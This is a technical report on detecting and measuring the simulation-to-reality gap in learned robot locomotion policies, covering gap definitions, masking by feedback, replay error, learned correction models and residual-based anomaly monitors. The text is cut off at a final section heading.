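# Detecting the simulation-to-reality gap in deployed robot control policies

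## What the gap is and what counts as detecting it

A robot control policy is a function, now usually a neural network, that turns a robot's observations into motor commands. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (Bao, Peng and Zhou, 2025) reports that a two-legged robot needs tens of millions of interactions to learn a stable gait. On hardware, that would mean months of continuous running, with wear and falls throughout. Engineers therefore usually train the policy in a physics simulator, a program that computes how the robot's body moves in response to commands, and then transfer it to the real robot.

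The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between the simulator and the real robot with its surroundings. Because of this gap, the real robot does not move exactly as the simulated one did. Most research on the gap tries to make it smaller or harmless. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) sorts the remedies into randomized training, more faithful simulators and adaptation on the robot. A detector instead leaves the policy and the simulator unchanged, and raises an alarm when data from the running robot no longer match what the simulator predicts or what earlier healthy operation looked like.

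### A policy on four legs

Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (*Isaac Sim-to-Real*, 2026) trained a walking policy for the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot with twelve motorized joints. They used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The reward was mainly for following a commanded speed with a regular gait. Training took about three hours on one graphics card, which simulated 4,096 copies of the robot at once.

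Every 20 milliseconds the policy receives 48 numbers. They give the velocity and rotation of the body, the direction of gravity, the user's command, the angle and speed of each joint, and the policy's own previous output. It returns twelve joint targets, that is, the angles the joints should move to. A simple low-level controller then turns each target into a torque. Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, write the rule for a similar robot as

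$$\tau = k_p\,(q_{\text{target}} - q) - k_d\,\dot q$$

where $q$ is the measured joint angle and $\dot q$ its speed. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the second like a damper. *Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion with Compliant Feet* (2026) describes the same arrangement on a custom-built robot, so the example is a fairly typical one.

With the Go1's values, $k_p = 20$ and $k_d = 0.5$, a target 0.1 radians ahead of a resting joint produces a torque of 2 newton-metres. Suppose that friction in the real gearbox cancels half a newton-metre of it. The joint then moves less in the next 20 milliseconds than it would in simulation. The shortfall appears in the next observation, and a policy that has learned to keep its legs on course will tend to set the next target farther ahead, which raises the torque. The foot lands roughly where it should, and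 someone watching the robot would notice nothing. But the log shows a joint that lags its target and a motor that works harder than it did in simulation, and detectors rely on traces like these.

### Three gaps

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, give formal definitions. Write $s$ for the state of the robot and its surroundings, $a$ for the command, $T(\cdot \mid s,a)$ for the distribution of the next state, and $O(\cdot \mid s)$ for the distribution of sensor readings in state $s$. The dynamics gap and the sensing gap (their term is "perception gap") are

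$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{real}}\big[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\big]$$

$$G_{\text{sens}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \text{real}}\big[D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big]$$

$D$ is some measure of how far apart two distributions are. The dynamics gap is the average difference between what happens next in reality and what the simulator computes for the same situation and command, taken over the situations the real robot encounters and the commands it receives in them. The sensing gap is the difference between real and simulated sensor readings for the same state.

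Both averages are taken over situations that the real robot meets, so a simulator can be badly wrong about stairs and the dynamics gap will still be small as long as the robot keeps to level floors. The formulas also use the true state, which is not available on a real robot. A detector has only sensor readings and commands, so it can at best estimate the averages, for instance by replaying logged commands in the simulator.

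The performance gap concerns results. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$, meaning the reward summed over a run, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$, and averaged over many runs:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\Big], \qquad G_{\text{perf}} = \big|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\big|$$

The performance gap is specific to a policy, so two policies trained in the same simulator for the same robot can have very different gaps. Because the gap is an absolute value, it is also positive when a policy does better on the real robot than in simulation, which seldom needs an alarm.

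The performance gap is also hard to measure. *Sim-to-Real* (2018), an early study of a trotting quadruped, measured it as this difference in return and found that results on the real robot varied widely, even though each controller ran three times. Aljalbout and colleagues add that the reward often depends on information that only a simulator can supply, such as exact collisions. On a deployed robot, one usually has to use a substitute, such as the error in following the commanded speed.

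Aljalbout and colleagues point out that removing the dynamics and sensing gaps is neither achievable in practice nor necessary, because transfer succeeds if the performance gap is small. Every real robot has some mismatch with its simulation from the start, so a detector needs a threshold for how much mismatch to report.

### Where the mismatch comes from

Contact is the best-known source of the gap. Real feet and floors deform, stick and slip, while simulators use point contacts and idealized friction to save time. People also have to measure or guess the simulator's values for friction, mass and inertia, so these can be wrong.

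Motors are another source of the gap, and a large one on legged robots. Many simulators assume that motors deliver exactly the torque commanded. In a real motor, current takes time to build up, so the motor acts as a filter that delays the commanded torque and flattens its peaks, as Bao and colleagues explain. Maximum torque also falls when the battery's voltage drops, which happens under load and with age. This loss may never be noticeable when a robot walks slowly, but it will be when the robot jumps. Delays also arise in communication between computers, in the motor electronics, and in firmware filters that manufacturers do not disclose. Aljalbout and colleagues put motors and their electronics in a separate category, the "actuation gap". This report includes them in the dynamics gap because they affect how the state evolves after a command.

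Simulators tend to add random sensor noise of a fixed size, whereas real sensor noise depends on motion and temperature and is correlated over time. Some readings, such as the Go1's forward speed, are estimated by a filter rather than measured directly. On Xie and colleagues' robot, accumulated accelerometer error biased the speed estimate, so the robot drifted across the floor while the operator was commanding it to step in place.

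Some of these differences are present from the start and stay constant. Others develop after deployment as motors heat up and parts wear, or appear when the robot carries a new payload.

### Domain randomization and what it conceals

The standard precaution is domain randomization, training the policy across many simulated worlds with varied physical and sensor parameters. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz varied the friction of the feet from 0.4 to 1.1 and scaled the masses of the robot's links by factors from 0.8 to 1.3. They also added noise to the sensor readings and pushed the simulated robot every 10 to 15 seconds. The values covered in training are called the training range. The reasoning is that if this range is wide enough to include the real robot, the policy should work there without further tuning. Choosing the range is still largely a matter of trial and judgement, according to Bao and colleagues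 and to He and Xu. A narrow range may miss the real robot, and one that is too wide produces overly cautious or unstable policies.

A policy trained in this way copes with differences inside the training range, so its behavior may not reveal them. *Sim-to-Real* compared two controllers under altered body inertia. The controller trained with randomization performed about equally well throughout, while the other's return could drop sharply once the inertia differed from the training value. The randomized controller walks better, but its performance is a worse indicator that the inertia has changed.

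Feedback control can compensate for a good deal of mismatch even without randomization, as in the invented case of the stiff gearbox. Xie and colleagues trained policies for the Laikago, another Unitree quadruped, without randomizing the dynamics, then tested the real robot under harder conditions, changing one factor at a time. While trotting, it stayed up with 10 kilograms of added load, with the spring constant $k_p$ cut from 40 to 27, and with a delay of 16 milliseconds. Mungai and Grizzle (2023), in *Optimizing Lead Time in Fall Detection for a Planar Bipedal Robot*, call this effect masking. The controller works against every deviation and so removes the evidence that a detector needs. In Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai (2025), *Standing Tall*, the standing controller keeps a simulated 48-kilogram biped upright under sudden pushes of up to about 207 newtons.

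Before the mismatch causes a visible failure, it reduces the robot's safety margin. In a pacing gait, where the two legs on one side swing together, Xie and colleagues' simulated robot could carry about 20 extra kilograms before it fell, while the real one could carry only 8. The real robot paced well without the load, even though it had less than half the carrying capacity it had in simulation. The exact figures deserve little weight because only one policy per gait was tested on hardware.

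Once the margin is gone, performance can drop quickly. In *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated humanoid perform a front flip under increasingly wide randomization. It succeeded in 100 percent of attempts at the base setting, 86.2 percent with the ranges doubled and 15.0 percent with the ranges quadrupled. Anyone using the success rate to gauge mismatch would have seen no problem until the robot's margin ran out.

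### Mismatch, harm and failure

"Detecting the gap" can refer to detecting at least three events, which the literature does not always distinguish. A mismatch exists when the robot's dynamics or sensing differ from the reference by more than some tolerance. The mismatch harms the task when it makes the robot do its job worse. The robot is about to fail when, under its present policy, it will soon fall or drop what it holds. A mismatch can exist without harming the task, and it can harm the task without the robot being about to fail.

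| Case | Mismatch | Harm from mismatch | About to fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A load makes the trunk 15 percent heavier, inside the training range; the robot keeps to the commanded speed | yes | no | no |
| A biased speed estimate makes the robot drift while it should step in place | yes | yes | no |
| A knee motor loses half its torque on a ramp and the trunk tips too far to recover | yes | yes | yes |
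| The robot matches its simulator, but stumbles into a rare posture that the policy handles badly | no | no | yes |

The fall in the last row is not evidence of a gap, because the simulated robot would have fallen from that posture too. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) note in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that a learned model can be wrong about rare inputs even when the conditions of use exactly match those of training.

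Existing detectors cover different columns of this table. *RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor designed to detect mismatch. The monitor runs alongside a humanoid's policy and uses a second network, trained on simulated runs, to score how far each sensor reading departs from its expected value. The data used to set the alarm threshold determine what counts as a departure. If the threshold is set with simulated data, the alarm responds to the constant difference between simulator and robot, which is useful for debugging a fresh transfer. If it is set with a few minutes of verified healthy operation on the real robot, that difference becomes part of the nominal condition, and the alarm responds to new events such as a collision or a weakened motor. A monitor calibrated on the real robot can therefore correctly stay silent even if the robot has never matched its simulator.

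*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) counts a change in the environment as a harmful shift only if it raises the policy's expected cost. If a drone's policy ignores lighting, for example, the detector should respond to denser obstacles but not to new lighting. The method derives a bound on the policy's expected cost during training and treats violations of that bound in deployment as statistical evidence of a harmful shift. It therefore needs the costs of completed runs, typically a handful, which is quick for a statistical test but too slow to prevent a robot's first fall. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) also defines the boundary by harm, using a method that abstains when the dynamics have changed too much for reliable execution.

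Ju and colleagues aim at failure. They call a policy viable in a state if no fall occurs within a short horizon of $H$ control steps, and train a network to estimate the probability

$$V^H(s_t) = \Pr\big(\Delta(s_t) > H\big)$$

where $\Delta(s_t)$ is the number of steps until some part of the robot other than its feet touches the ground. They chose this criterion over the more obvious one, deviation from the planned motion, because a robot often survives such deviations. The price is that the estimate is indifferent to causes. A shove, a badly trained policy and a failing motor all look alike to it if they lead to the same state.

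A detector's score on one of these events does not show how well it detects another. For example, a perfect mismatch monitor raises an alarm in the first row of the table, but an operator who only wants to know whether the robot can keep working will consider that a false alarm. A perfect fall predictor raises no alarm in either of the first two rows.

### Measuring a detector on one timeline

Take an invented run of the four-legged robot, in which a gearbox begins to bind.

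| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The robot starts walking; everything is nominal |
| 12.0 s | The gearbox begins to bind: the mismatch starts |
| 13.5 s | The alarm sounds |
| 15.0 s | The robot drops below the commanded speed: the task suffers |
| 17.0 s | The trunk hits the ground: failure |

The detection delay is the time from the start of the mismatch to the alarm, here 1.5 seconds. The lead time is the time from the alarm to the failure, here 3.5 seconds. Together they make up the 5 seconds the fault takes to make the robot fall, so a longer delay means a shorter lead time. A run without a fall can have a detection delay but no lead time. If a paper reports only delays, readers can't tell whether the alarms came early enough to be useful.

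The remaining measures need many runs. Suppose the gearbox binds in 20 runs and the alarm sounds in 17 of those. The true positive rate, the share of runs with a real anomaly in which the alarm sounds, is then 85 percent. If the alarm sounds at least once in 1 of 50 nominal runs, the episode false positive rate is 2 percent. Neither figure accounts for timing. An alarm at 16.9 seconds on the timeline above would count as a true positive with a tenth of a second to spare. An alarm at 5 seconds, before anything was wrong, would also count unless the evaluation checks for early alarms.

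Some studies compute false alarm rates per time step rather than per episode. *SafeFall* (2025), which predicts humanoid falls, reports that its predictor misclassifies well below 0.1 percent of stable states as falling at a lead time of 410 milliseconds. A minute of walking at 50 decisions per second contains 3,000 such states, so this figure is not comparable with a false positive rate per episode.

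AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random anomalous case scores higher than a random nominal one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. Suppose three faulty runs reach peak anomaly scores of 9, 6 and 3, and two nominal runs reach 4 and 2. The faulty run scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. AUROC is convenient for comparing methods but can overstate how well they would work in deployment, where an alarm has to use one particular threshold, normally a strict one. In Munn and colleagues' simulations, the LSTM-VAE, a widely used type of anomaly detector, reached a respectable average AUROC of 0.77. But when the threshold was set so that only 0.5 percent of nominal runs produced an alarm, it caught between 30 and 44 percent of the anomalies, depending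 on the task. Their own monitor, with an AUROC of 0.92, caught 67 to 75 percent.

### Early enough and rarely enough

An alarm is useful if it comes early enough to act on and false alarms are rare enough for it to be believed. The lead time needed depends on the action. Mungai and Grizzle, and later Prabhakaran and colleagues, use a minimum of 0.2 seconds for a robot that has to catch itself by reflex, while an operator who has to walk over and press a button needs several seconds. The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Ju and colleagues allow them in at most 1 percent of stable episodes, because each one interrupts a flip that would have succeeded. A looser limit would do if the robot only responded by walking more slowly for a while.

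Early warning conflicts with avoiding false alarms, and better engineering can reduce this conflict but not remove it. Mungai and Grizzle consider two pushes of nearly equal strength, only one of which topples the robot. Early on, the two runs look almost the same. A detector that sounds then will give ample warning of the fall, but it will also sound for the robot that would have recovered. Waiting until the runs separate uses up the lead time. *SafeFall* reports a setting that lengthened its warning considerably and describes the drawback as minimal, yet the share of misclassified stable states rose from 0.06 to 0.16 percent, nearly threefold. Lead times and false alarm rates are therefore informative only when reported together, measured at the same threshold.

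## Comparing the robot with its simulator before deployment

The first check needs only a log and the simulator. An engineer runs the robot for a minute or less and records every command along with the sensor readings. The engineer then puts the simulated robot in the recorded starting state, sends it the same commands at the same times, and compares the two motions. Because the commands come from the log, the policy cannot react to what happens in the simulator, which removes much of the masking that feedback causes on a running robot. In the stiff gearbox example, the policy had set its targets farther ahead to compensate for friction. The simulated joint receives the same targets without the friction, so it overshoots.

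Aljalbout and colleagues define the replay error as

$$E_{\text{replay}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\| s_t^{\text{sim}} - s_t^{\text{real}} \big\|^2$$

where $T$ is the number of time steps. A state mixes metres, radians and speeds, so an engineer has to scale these quantities first or report each one separately. When the commands are joint targets, the low-level controller still runs inside the simulator and pulls each joint towards its target. Joint angles therefore stay fairly close to the recording even in a poor simulator, while the position of the body, which no controller holds in place, drifts away. Gross errors, such as scrambled or inverted command channels, show up at once.

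Published replays give a rough idea of how large the gap normally is. *FactoryBench* (2026) replays 1,155 recordings of a small industrial arm, the UR3, in simulation and reports a median joint error of 2.83 degrees and a tool position error of about 13 millimetres. *A Sim-to-Real Integration Pipeline for Training and Deployment of Chunk-Based VLA Manipulation* (2026) instead runs simulated trajectories on a real Franka arm. Across 200 cube-pushing runs, the paths differed by less than a centimetre on average, and they differed most while the arm was in contact. That average includes the real controller's tracking error, so the physical mismatch could be larger or smaller by an unknown amount.

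A mismatch between the simulated and real surroundings can also look like motor error. In *QuadVerse* (2026), a quadruped's replayed joint angles were off by 0.127 radians on average. A learned motor correction reduced this error to 0.064 radians when fitted on flat simulated ground, and to 0.043 when fitted on simulated terrain that matched the real terrain.

The measured gap also depends on which signal is compared. *DeepInsight II* (2026) compares two versions of a humanoid controller in simulation and on the robot. For both versions, the joint-position error was about 22 percent larger on the robot. But the highest values of jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, were 36 percent larger on the robot for one version and 17 percent larger for the other. No single threshold identifies a bad replay. A sensible test is to run the same commands on the robot several times and check whether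 the simulator differs from the real runs by more than they differ from one another.

### Long replays and short windows

If the simulated robot walks 0.01 metres per second too fast and the simulator is otherwise accurate, the real and simulated robots are 1 centimetre apart after one second and 10 centimetres apart after ten, although the speed mismatch has stayed the same. Because the formula squares the differences, the ten-second replay error is a hundred times the one-second error, so a replay error means very little without its duration.

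Other errors grow faster. An acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces a 50-centimetre difference after ten seconds. Contact can be worse still, since a simulated foot that lands slightly late may slip where the real one gripped, after which the two robots move differently. *R2S-Eval* (2026) notes that a small error in an object's starting pose can turn a real success into a simulated failure. Its replay procedure tries up to eight slightly different starting poses and stops at the first success. That is reasonable for producing simulated data, but using it to measure the gap could hide the gap, because the procedure searches for a pose that makes the simulation succeed.

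The remedy is to cut the log into short windows and restart the simulator from the measured state at the start of each. With half-second windows, the speed error above leaves the simulator off by the same 5 millimetres at the end of every window, which is easy to recognize as a constant bias. If a foot slips once, four seconds into the run, only the window containing the slip stands out, whereas in an uninterrupted replay everything after the slip would be wrong.

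Windows can also be too short. In a single 20-millisecond control step, the speed error moves the robot by 0.2 millimetres, which sensor noise easily hides. Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, tried fixed windows between 0.05 and 2 seconds when fitting a simulator to a quadruped. A random mix of lengths worked best. Short windows missed effects that take time to build up, and open-loop replay became unstable over long ones.

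Restarting is difficult in practice because the measured state must include the body's position and velocity, which onboard sensors do not measure directly. Many laboratories therefore use motion capture, in which external cameras track markers on the robot. Even motion capture may not be precise enough when the feet are on the ground, because many simulators let a foot sink slightly into the floor and compute the contact force from the depth. In *Contact-UAN*, Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that raising their simulated humanoid by 2 millimetres cut the supporting force by about half. A replay that starts at the wrong height begins with the wrong load on every leg joint, and the resulting error looks like a motor problem. To correct the height, the researchers trained a network in simulation to infer, from onboard signals, the foot height and tilt that would reproduce the real load,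 assuming flat ground.

### Whether simulation ranks policies correctly

The sim-to-real correlation coefficient (SRCC) often appears alongside replay error, but it answers a different question: do policies that score better in simulation also score better on the robot? If policy $i$ scores $x_i$ in simulation and $y_i$ in reality, with averages $\bar x$ and $\bar y$, then

$$\text{SRCC} = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

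In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) introduced the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient, which measures how closely policies' performance in simulation tracks their performance on a real robot. They scanned a laboratory room, built a simulated copy, and ran nine navigation policies in the simulation and on a small wheeled robot in the real room. For success rates, the coefficient was only 0.18. The simulator let robots slide along walls after hitting them, and policies had learned to use this as a shortcut, but the real robot stopped when it hit a wall. Changing a few simulator settings raised the coefficient to 0.844.

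The correlation coefficient can be high even when the gap is large. If three policies succeed in 90, 80 and 70 percent of simulated trials and in 60, 50 and 40 percent of real ones, the coefficient is exactly 1, yet each policy's success rate is 30 percentage points lower on the real robot. *DREAM* (2026) reports a milder case, with coefficients of 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks in a simulation that underestimated real success. Each coefficient is based on only three policies, so it is weak evidence of general agreement.

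Correlation measures ranking imperfectly, because two nearly equal policies can swap places without changing it much. *SimFoundry* (2026) therefore adds the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, this measure takes the largest difference in real score between that policy and any other that simulation ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these values over all policies. Zero means that simulation ordered every pair correctly. Both measures help a team decide which policy to deploy. However, they require real trials of several policies, and they don't change when a fault lowers every policy's real score by the same amount, so they do little to show whether a particular robot differs from its simulator.

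### Learning the missing command

Replay error measures the mismatch between the robot's motion and the simulator's. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, convert it into a mismatch in the commands, which they can examine joint by joint. Their robot is the Unitree G1, a humanoid 1.35 metres tall with 23 controlled joints. They train policies in simulation to imitate human movements from video, such as kicks and jumps, then run them on the real robot while motion capture and onboard sensors record its state.

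They replay the recordings in the simulator with one addition. At each step, a second network takes the current state $s_t$ and the recorded command $a_t$ and produces an extra command $\Delta a_t$, so that the simulator computes

$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}(s_t,\; a_t + \Delta a_t)$$

Reinforcement learning trains this correction model to bring the simulated motion close to the recorded one, with a penalty on large corrections. The penalty discourages corrections that the data do not require, which makes the result easier to interpret. In a perfect simulator, the best correction would be zero. If the real motors are weaker than the simulated ones, the network learns to reduce the leg commands until the simulated robot fails to jump, as the real one did. Gao and colleagues then freeze the correction model, retrain the policy in the corrected simulator, and run only the retrained policy on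 the robot.

The average size of the correction at each joint maps the mismatch. In the published map, the corrections are larger in the legs than in the arms, largest at the ankle pitch joint, and different on the left and right sides. However, this map compares two simulators, with Isaac Sim standing in for the real world, so it illustrates the technique but does not measure the real G1's mismatch. The map shows where the commands need to change, which may not be where the cause lies. For instance, an unmodelled load on the trunk would probably appear as corrections in the legs.

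The same pair of simulators provides the replay errors, measured as the average position error of the robot's body parts:

| Length of replay | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 19.5 mm | 19.9 mm |
| 0.5 s | 33.3 mm | 26.8 mm |
| 1.0 s | 80.8 mm | 37.9 mm |

The correction halves the error at one second but makes no difference at a quarter of a second, so a test using only the shortest window would not have shown its benefit.

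The hardware experiment was much more limited. Correcting all 23 joints would have taken more than 400 recorded clips, and the movements overheated the motors; two robots broke during data collection. Gao and colleagues therefore collected only 100 clips and corrected only the four ankle joints, partly because the G1's ankle linkage is hard to simulate. A model that corrects only the ankles cannot show a mismatch at the knee, and its ankle corrections may partly compensate for one. After retraining, the real robot's tracking error fell from 61.2 to 50.2 millimetres on a kick, and from 159 to 112 millimetres on a one-legged balancing move absent from the correction model's training data. These figures measure how well the new policy follows its reference motion, so they are indirect evidence that the correction captured the real mismatch. In a control experiment between simulators, retraining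 with random changes to the commands also helped, but less than retraining with the learned correction, which gives some support to that interpretation.

Fey and colleagues later applied the same idea to the G1 with 6.5 minutes of walking data and no motion capture. The correction model reduced the mismatch in total torque by 69 percent on recordings of running, which it had not seen in training. To reduce the data needed, they train one network for each type of motor and share it among all joints with that type. The drawback for a detector is that the model describes the motor type, so a single worn motor among healthy ones would hardly show.

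### Comparing distributions instead of trajectories

Dao and Fern (2026), in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, do away with alignment altogether. They run the same policy with the same speed commands in simulation and on the robot, then discard the order of the readings and compare only how often each value occurs. Their measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is simple for a single quantity. Sort the $n$ real readings and the $n$ simulated ones, pair them from smallest to largest, and average the differences:

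$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big| x_{(i)} - y_{(i)} \big|$$

Suppose a real joint passes through 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 radians while the simulated one, at a different point in its stride, passes through 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3. Comparing the angles at each time step gives an average difference of 0.27 radians, although the gait is the same. The Wasserstein distance is zero because it ignores the order of the angles. If the simulated joint peaked at only 0.4 radians, the distance would be 0.03 radians, reflecting a real difference in gait.

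Dao and Fern compute this distance for the position, speed and command of every joint. They scale the values so that each kind of signal counts about equally, average over the joints and add the three results. Including the commands is important because the policy reacts in both runs, and a mismatch that its corrections hide in the joint angles still shows in its commands.

They first tested the method on a simulated Unitree Go2 quadruped with six altered friction and motor inertia values, and searched for the values that minimized the distance. Without noise, minimizing the distance recovered them about as well as comparing the signals in time. With strong torque noise and the logs shifted by up to a tenth of a second, the method's average error was 18.7 percent, against 86.3 percent for comparing the same signals in time. A comparison in time with access to the body's true position and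 velocity was off by 37.8 percent.

For the real Go2, 64 four-second runs provided enough data. Dao and Fern tied a spring to one hind leg, fitted a torque correction for the affected joint by minimizing the distance between simulated and real runs, and retrained the policy. Before the correction, the robot strayed by more than 2 metres on some four-second trials and failed completely at walking to one side. Afterwards it stayed within half a metre of its target along each axis. In a second experiment, an unmodified Go2 walked on its hind legs. Its worst error, forward drift during a sideways walk, fell from 1.2 metres to 0.2 metres. In both experiments the distance evidently reflected a real difference between the robot and its simulator, but Dao and Fern did not set an alarm threshold or count false alarms in either.

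Because the method discards time, it assigns a distance of zero to two motions that contain the same values in a different order. It can also miss a change in the coordination between joints, since it treats each joint separately. The method also needs usable data. When Dao and Fern tried the Digit humanoid, it fell every time it walked backwards, so they had no recording of backward walking to match. The falls varied too much to compare, and a search could in principle match them with any simulator setting that makes the robot fall.

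### Motions that expose a wrong parameter

A replay can closely match the robot's motion even when one of the simulator's parameters is badly wrong. The trunk's rotational inertia, for example, affects the motion only when the trunk's rotation speeds up or slows down. In steady walking the trunk stays nearly level, so a simulator with twice the correct inertia may predict almost the same motion. The error becomes noticeable only when the robot pitches or rolls quickly.

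Fisher information expresses how much a recording can reveal about a parameter. Sobanbabu and colleagues approximate it as

$$F \approx \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top}\right]$$

where $f$ is the simulator's prediction of the next state, $\theta$ the list of parameters and $\sigma$ the size of the random noise. The derivative says how much the prediction changes when a parameter changes. If it is close to zero throughout a recording, the recording contains almost no information about that parameter. The inverse of $F$ is a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate, so a motion that doubles the derivative of a single parameter makes the same precision possible with a quarter of the data.

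The SPI-Active method has two stages. First, the robot performs hand-chosen movements, and a search finds the mass, centre of mass, inertia and motor limits that make short stretches of simulation best match the recording. Then a second search uses these estimates to look for the commands that would make a new recording most informative. It varies the speed, turning rate, gait, pitch and roll requested from a trained walking policy, and penalizes sequences that make the simulated robot fall. Using a trained policy avoids the erratic movements that optimizing motor commands directly can produce. The robot performs the chosen sequences, and the first search runs again on the new data. These sequences were faster than the ordinary ones and included more pronking, a gait in which all four feet leave the ground together.

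The tests used a Go2 carrying a 4.7-kilogram payload. On a separate minute of remote-controlled driving, the error in predicted body position was 13 percent lower than the nominal simulator's after the first stage and 33 percent lower after the second. Informative motions helped most clearly in a task that required the robot to pitch and roll on command. A policy trained with the first-stage parameters had only 4 percent less error than the original policy, while one trained with the second-stage parameters had 27 percent less.

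The estimates themselves were less convincing. The fitted mass rose by only 2.44 kilograms, about half the payload's mass, and the fitted inertia about the roll axis was nearly sixteen times its value without the payload. Sobanbabu and colleagues consider the inertia values implausible and suspect that the robot still pitched and rolled too little to estimate them accurately. Errors in several parameters can offset one another, so a simulator with wrong values can still predict the motion well. A change in the fitted parameters is therefore good evidence that the robot differs from the simulator, but much weaker evidence for the particular values.

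### Changes after the recording

All these checks describe the robot as it was when someone recorded it. A log made on a new robot with a full battery and cool motors does not show later wear or lost torque. *HumanoidNDM* (2026) gives examples of what a deployed G1 may encounter, including weights on its calves, elastic bands on its wrists and a damaged arm motor. In simulated tests with added weight, weakened joint control and lower friction, the correction model from ASAP reduced the position error of the robot's links by 23 percent on average. The model first needed 200 recordings made under the new conditions, so someone already had to know they were needed.

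If a robot performs the same short routine every morning, an engineer can compare its replay error with the first day's, which may reveal wear or a payload left on overnight. A load picked up at noon will go unnoticed until the next morning unless the robot also compares predictions with measurements, or estimates its physical parameters, while it works.

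## Measuring prediction error while the robot runs

Picking up a load changes a robot's motion within a few control steps. A monitor can detect this change with a model that predicts the next sensor readings at every step. The difference between the prediction and the measurement is called the residual. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) introduced benchmarks for detecting changed dynamics in reinforcement learning, and its main baseline used such prediction errors.

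The model restarts from the latest measurement for each prediction, so its errors do not accumulate as they do in a long replay. But as with the shortest replay windows, noise can easily hide the mismatch in a single step. Most refinements of the residual are designed to recover that mismatch.

### Forward-model error

The simplest residual comes from a forward model $\hat f$, which predicts the next state from the current one and the command:

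$$e_t = s_{t+1} - \hat f(s_t, a_t)$$

On a real robot, $s$ is the available sensor data, often proprioception over the last few steps, because a single reading leaves out quantities such as the body's speed. An engineer scales each channel of $e_t$ by its normal variation and uses the length of the scaled vector as the anomaly score. The monitor needs only a record of the commands and the sensors that already feed the policy.

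The calculation takes little time. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, compared fifteen detectors in six simulated environments, from a lunar lander to a humanoid. Their plain forward-error detector, one small network, took 0.6 microseconds per step. They timed it on whole recorded runs, so a robot that handles one step at a time would probably need longer. However, a robot making 50 decisions per second has 20,000 microseconds for each one.

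Forward error responds to anything that changes the motion a command produces, such as a weak motor, a payload or a slipping foot. It also responds when a sensor jumps or drops out. It detects late sensor readings poorly, because a reading from a few steps ago still looks normal. With delayed observations, the detector that performed best overall in the comparison reached an AUROC of only about 0.68 in the two environments that allowed the test.

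### Dividing by the expected spread

An error of 0.01 radians means little while a foot strikes the ground, when prediction is hard, and a good deal more while the leg swings freely. The model can therefore output a spread $\sigma$ along with its prediction $\mu$. For sensor channel $i$, the scaled error and the negative log-likelihood are

$$z_{t,i} = \frac{s_{t+1,i} - \mu_{t,i}}{\sigma_{t,i}}, \qquad \ell_{t,i} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{t,i}^2 + \log 2\pi\sigma_{t,i}^2\big)$$

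The first measures how far the reading is from the prediction, in units of the spread. The second is large when the reading is improbable under a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, and minimizing it on nominal data trains the network to output both the prediction and the spread. The extra computation is small. The humanoid monitor of Munn and colleagues, which computes a negative log-likelihood for every channel, takes 1.63 milliseconds of each 20-millisecond step.

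The two scores are not interchangeable, because the negative log-likelihood includes the logarithm of the spread. A reading that matches its prediction exactly when the spread is 0.05 has the same negative log-likelihood as a reading 2.1 spreads off when the spread is 0.005. The raw likelihood therefore varies with the difficulty of the movement, and only a departure from its usual value for that movement can indicate a mismatch.

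Scaling the prediction error, by dividing it by the predicted spread, helps most when the sensors are noisy. In *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026) recorded 240 runs of a robotic crane steered by human operators. In 160 of them, something struck the payload or one of the three motors lost part or all of its speed. They scored detectors by average precision, the share of alarms that are genuine, averaged over all detection rates; random scores reached 0.17. Scaling raised average precision from 0.88 to 0.90 with motion capture, and from 0.55 to 0.59 when ordinary cameras estimated the crane's state. No scaling made up for the cameras' noisier measurements.

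Some detectors instead obtain a spread by training several models on resampled versions of the same data and measuring how much their predictions differ. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) explains that the predictions of such an ensemble often differ more where it had little training data. Measuring this disagreement does not require the next measurement from the robot, but that is also a weakness. If a motor fails in a familiar posture, the predictions still agree, even though the robot does not make the predicted motion. In Mittag and colleagues' comparison, disagreement alone took 27 steps on average to raise an alarm, and plain forward error took 12.

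### One joint, twenty readings

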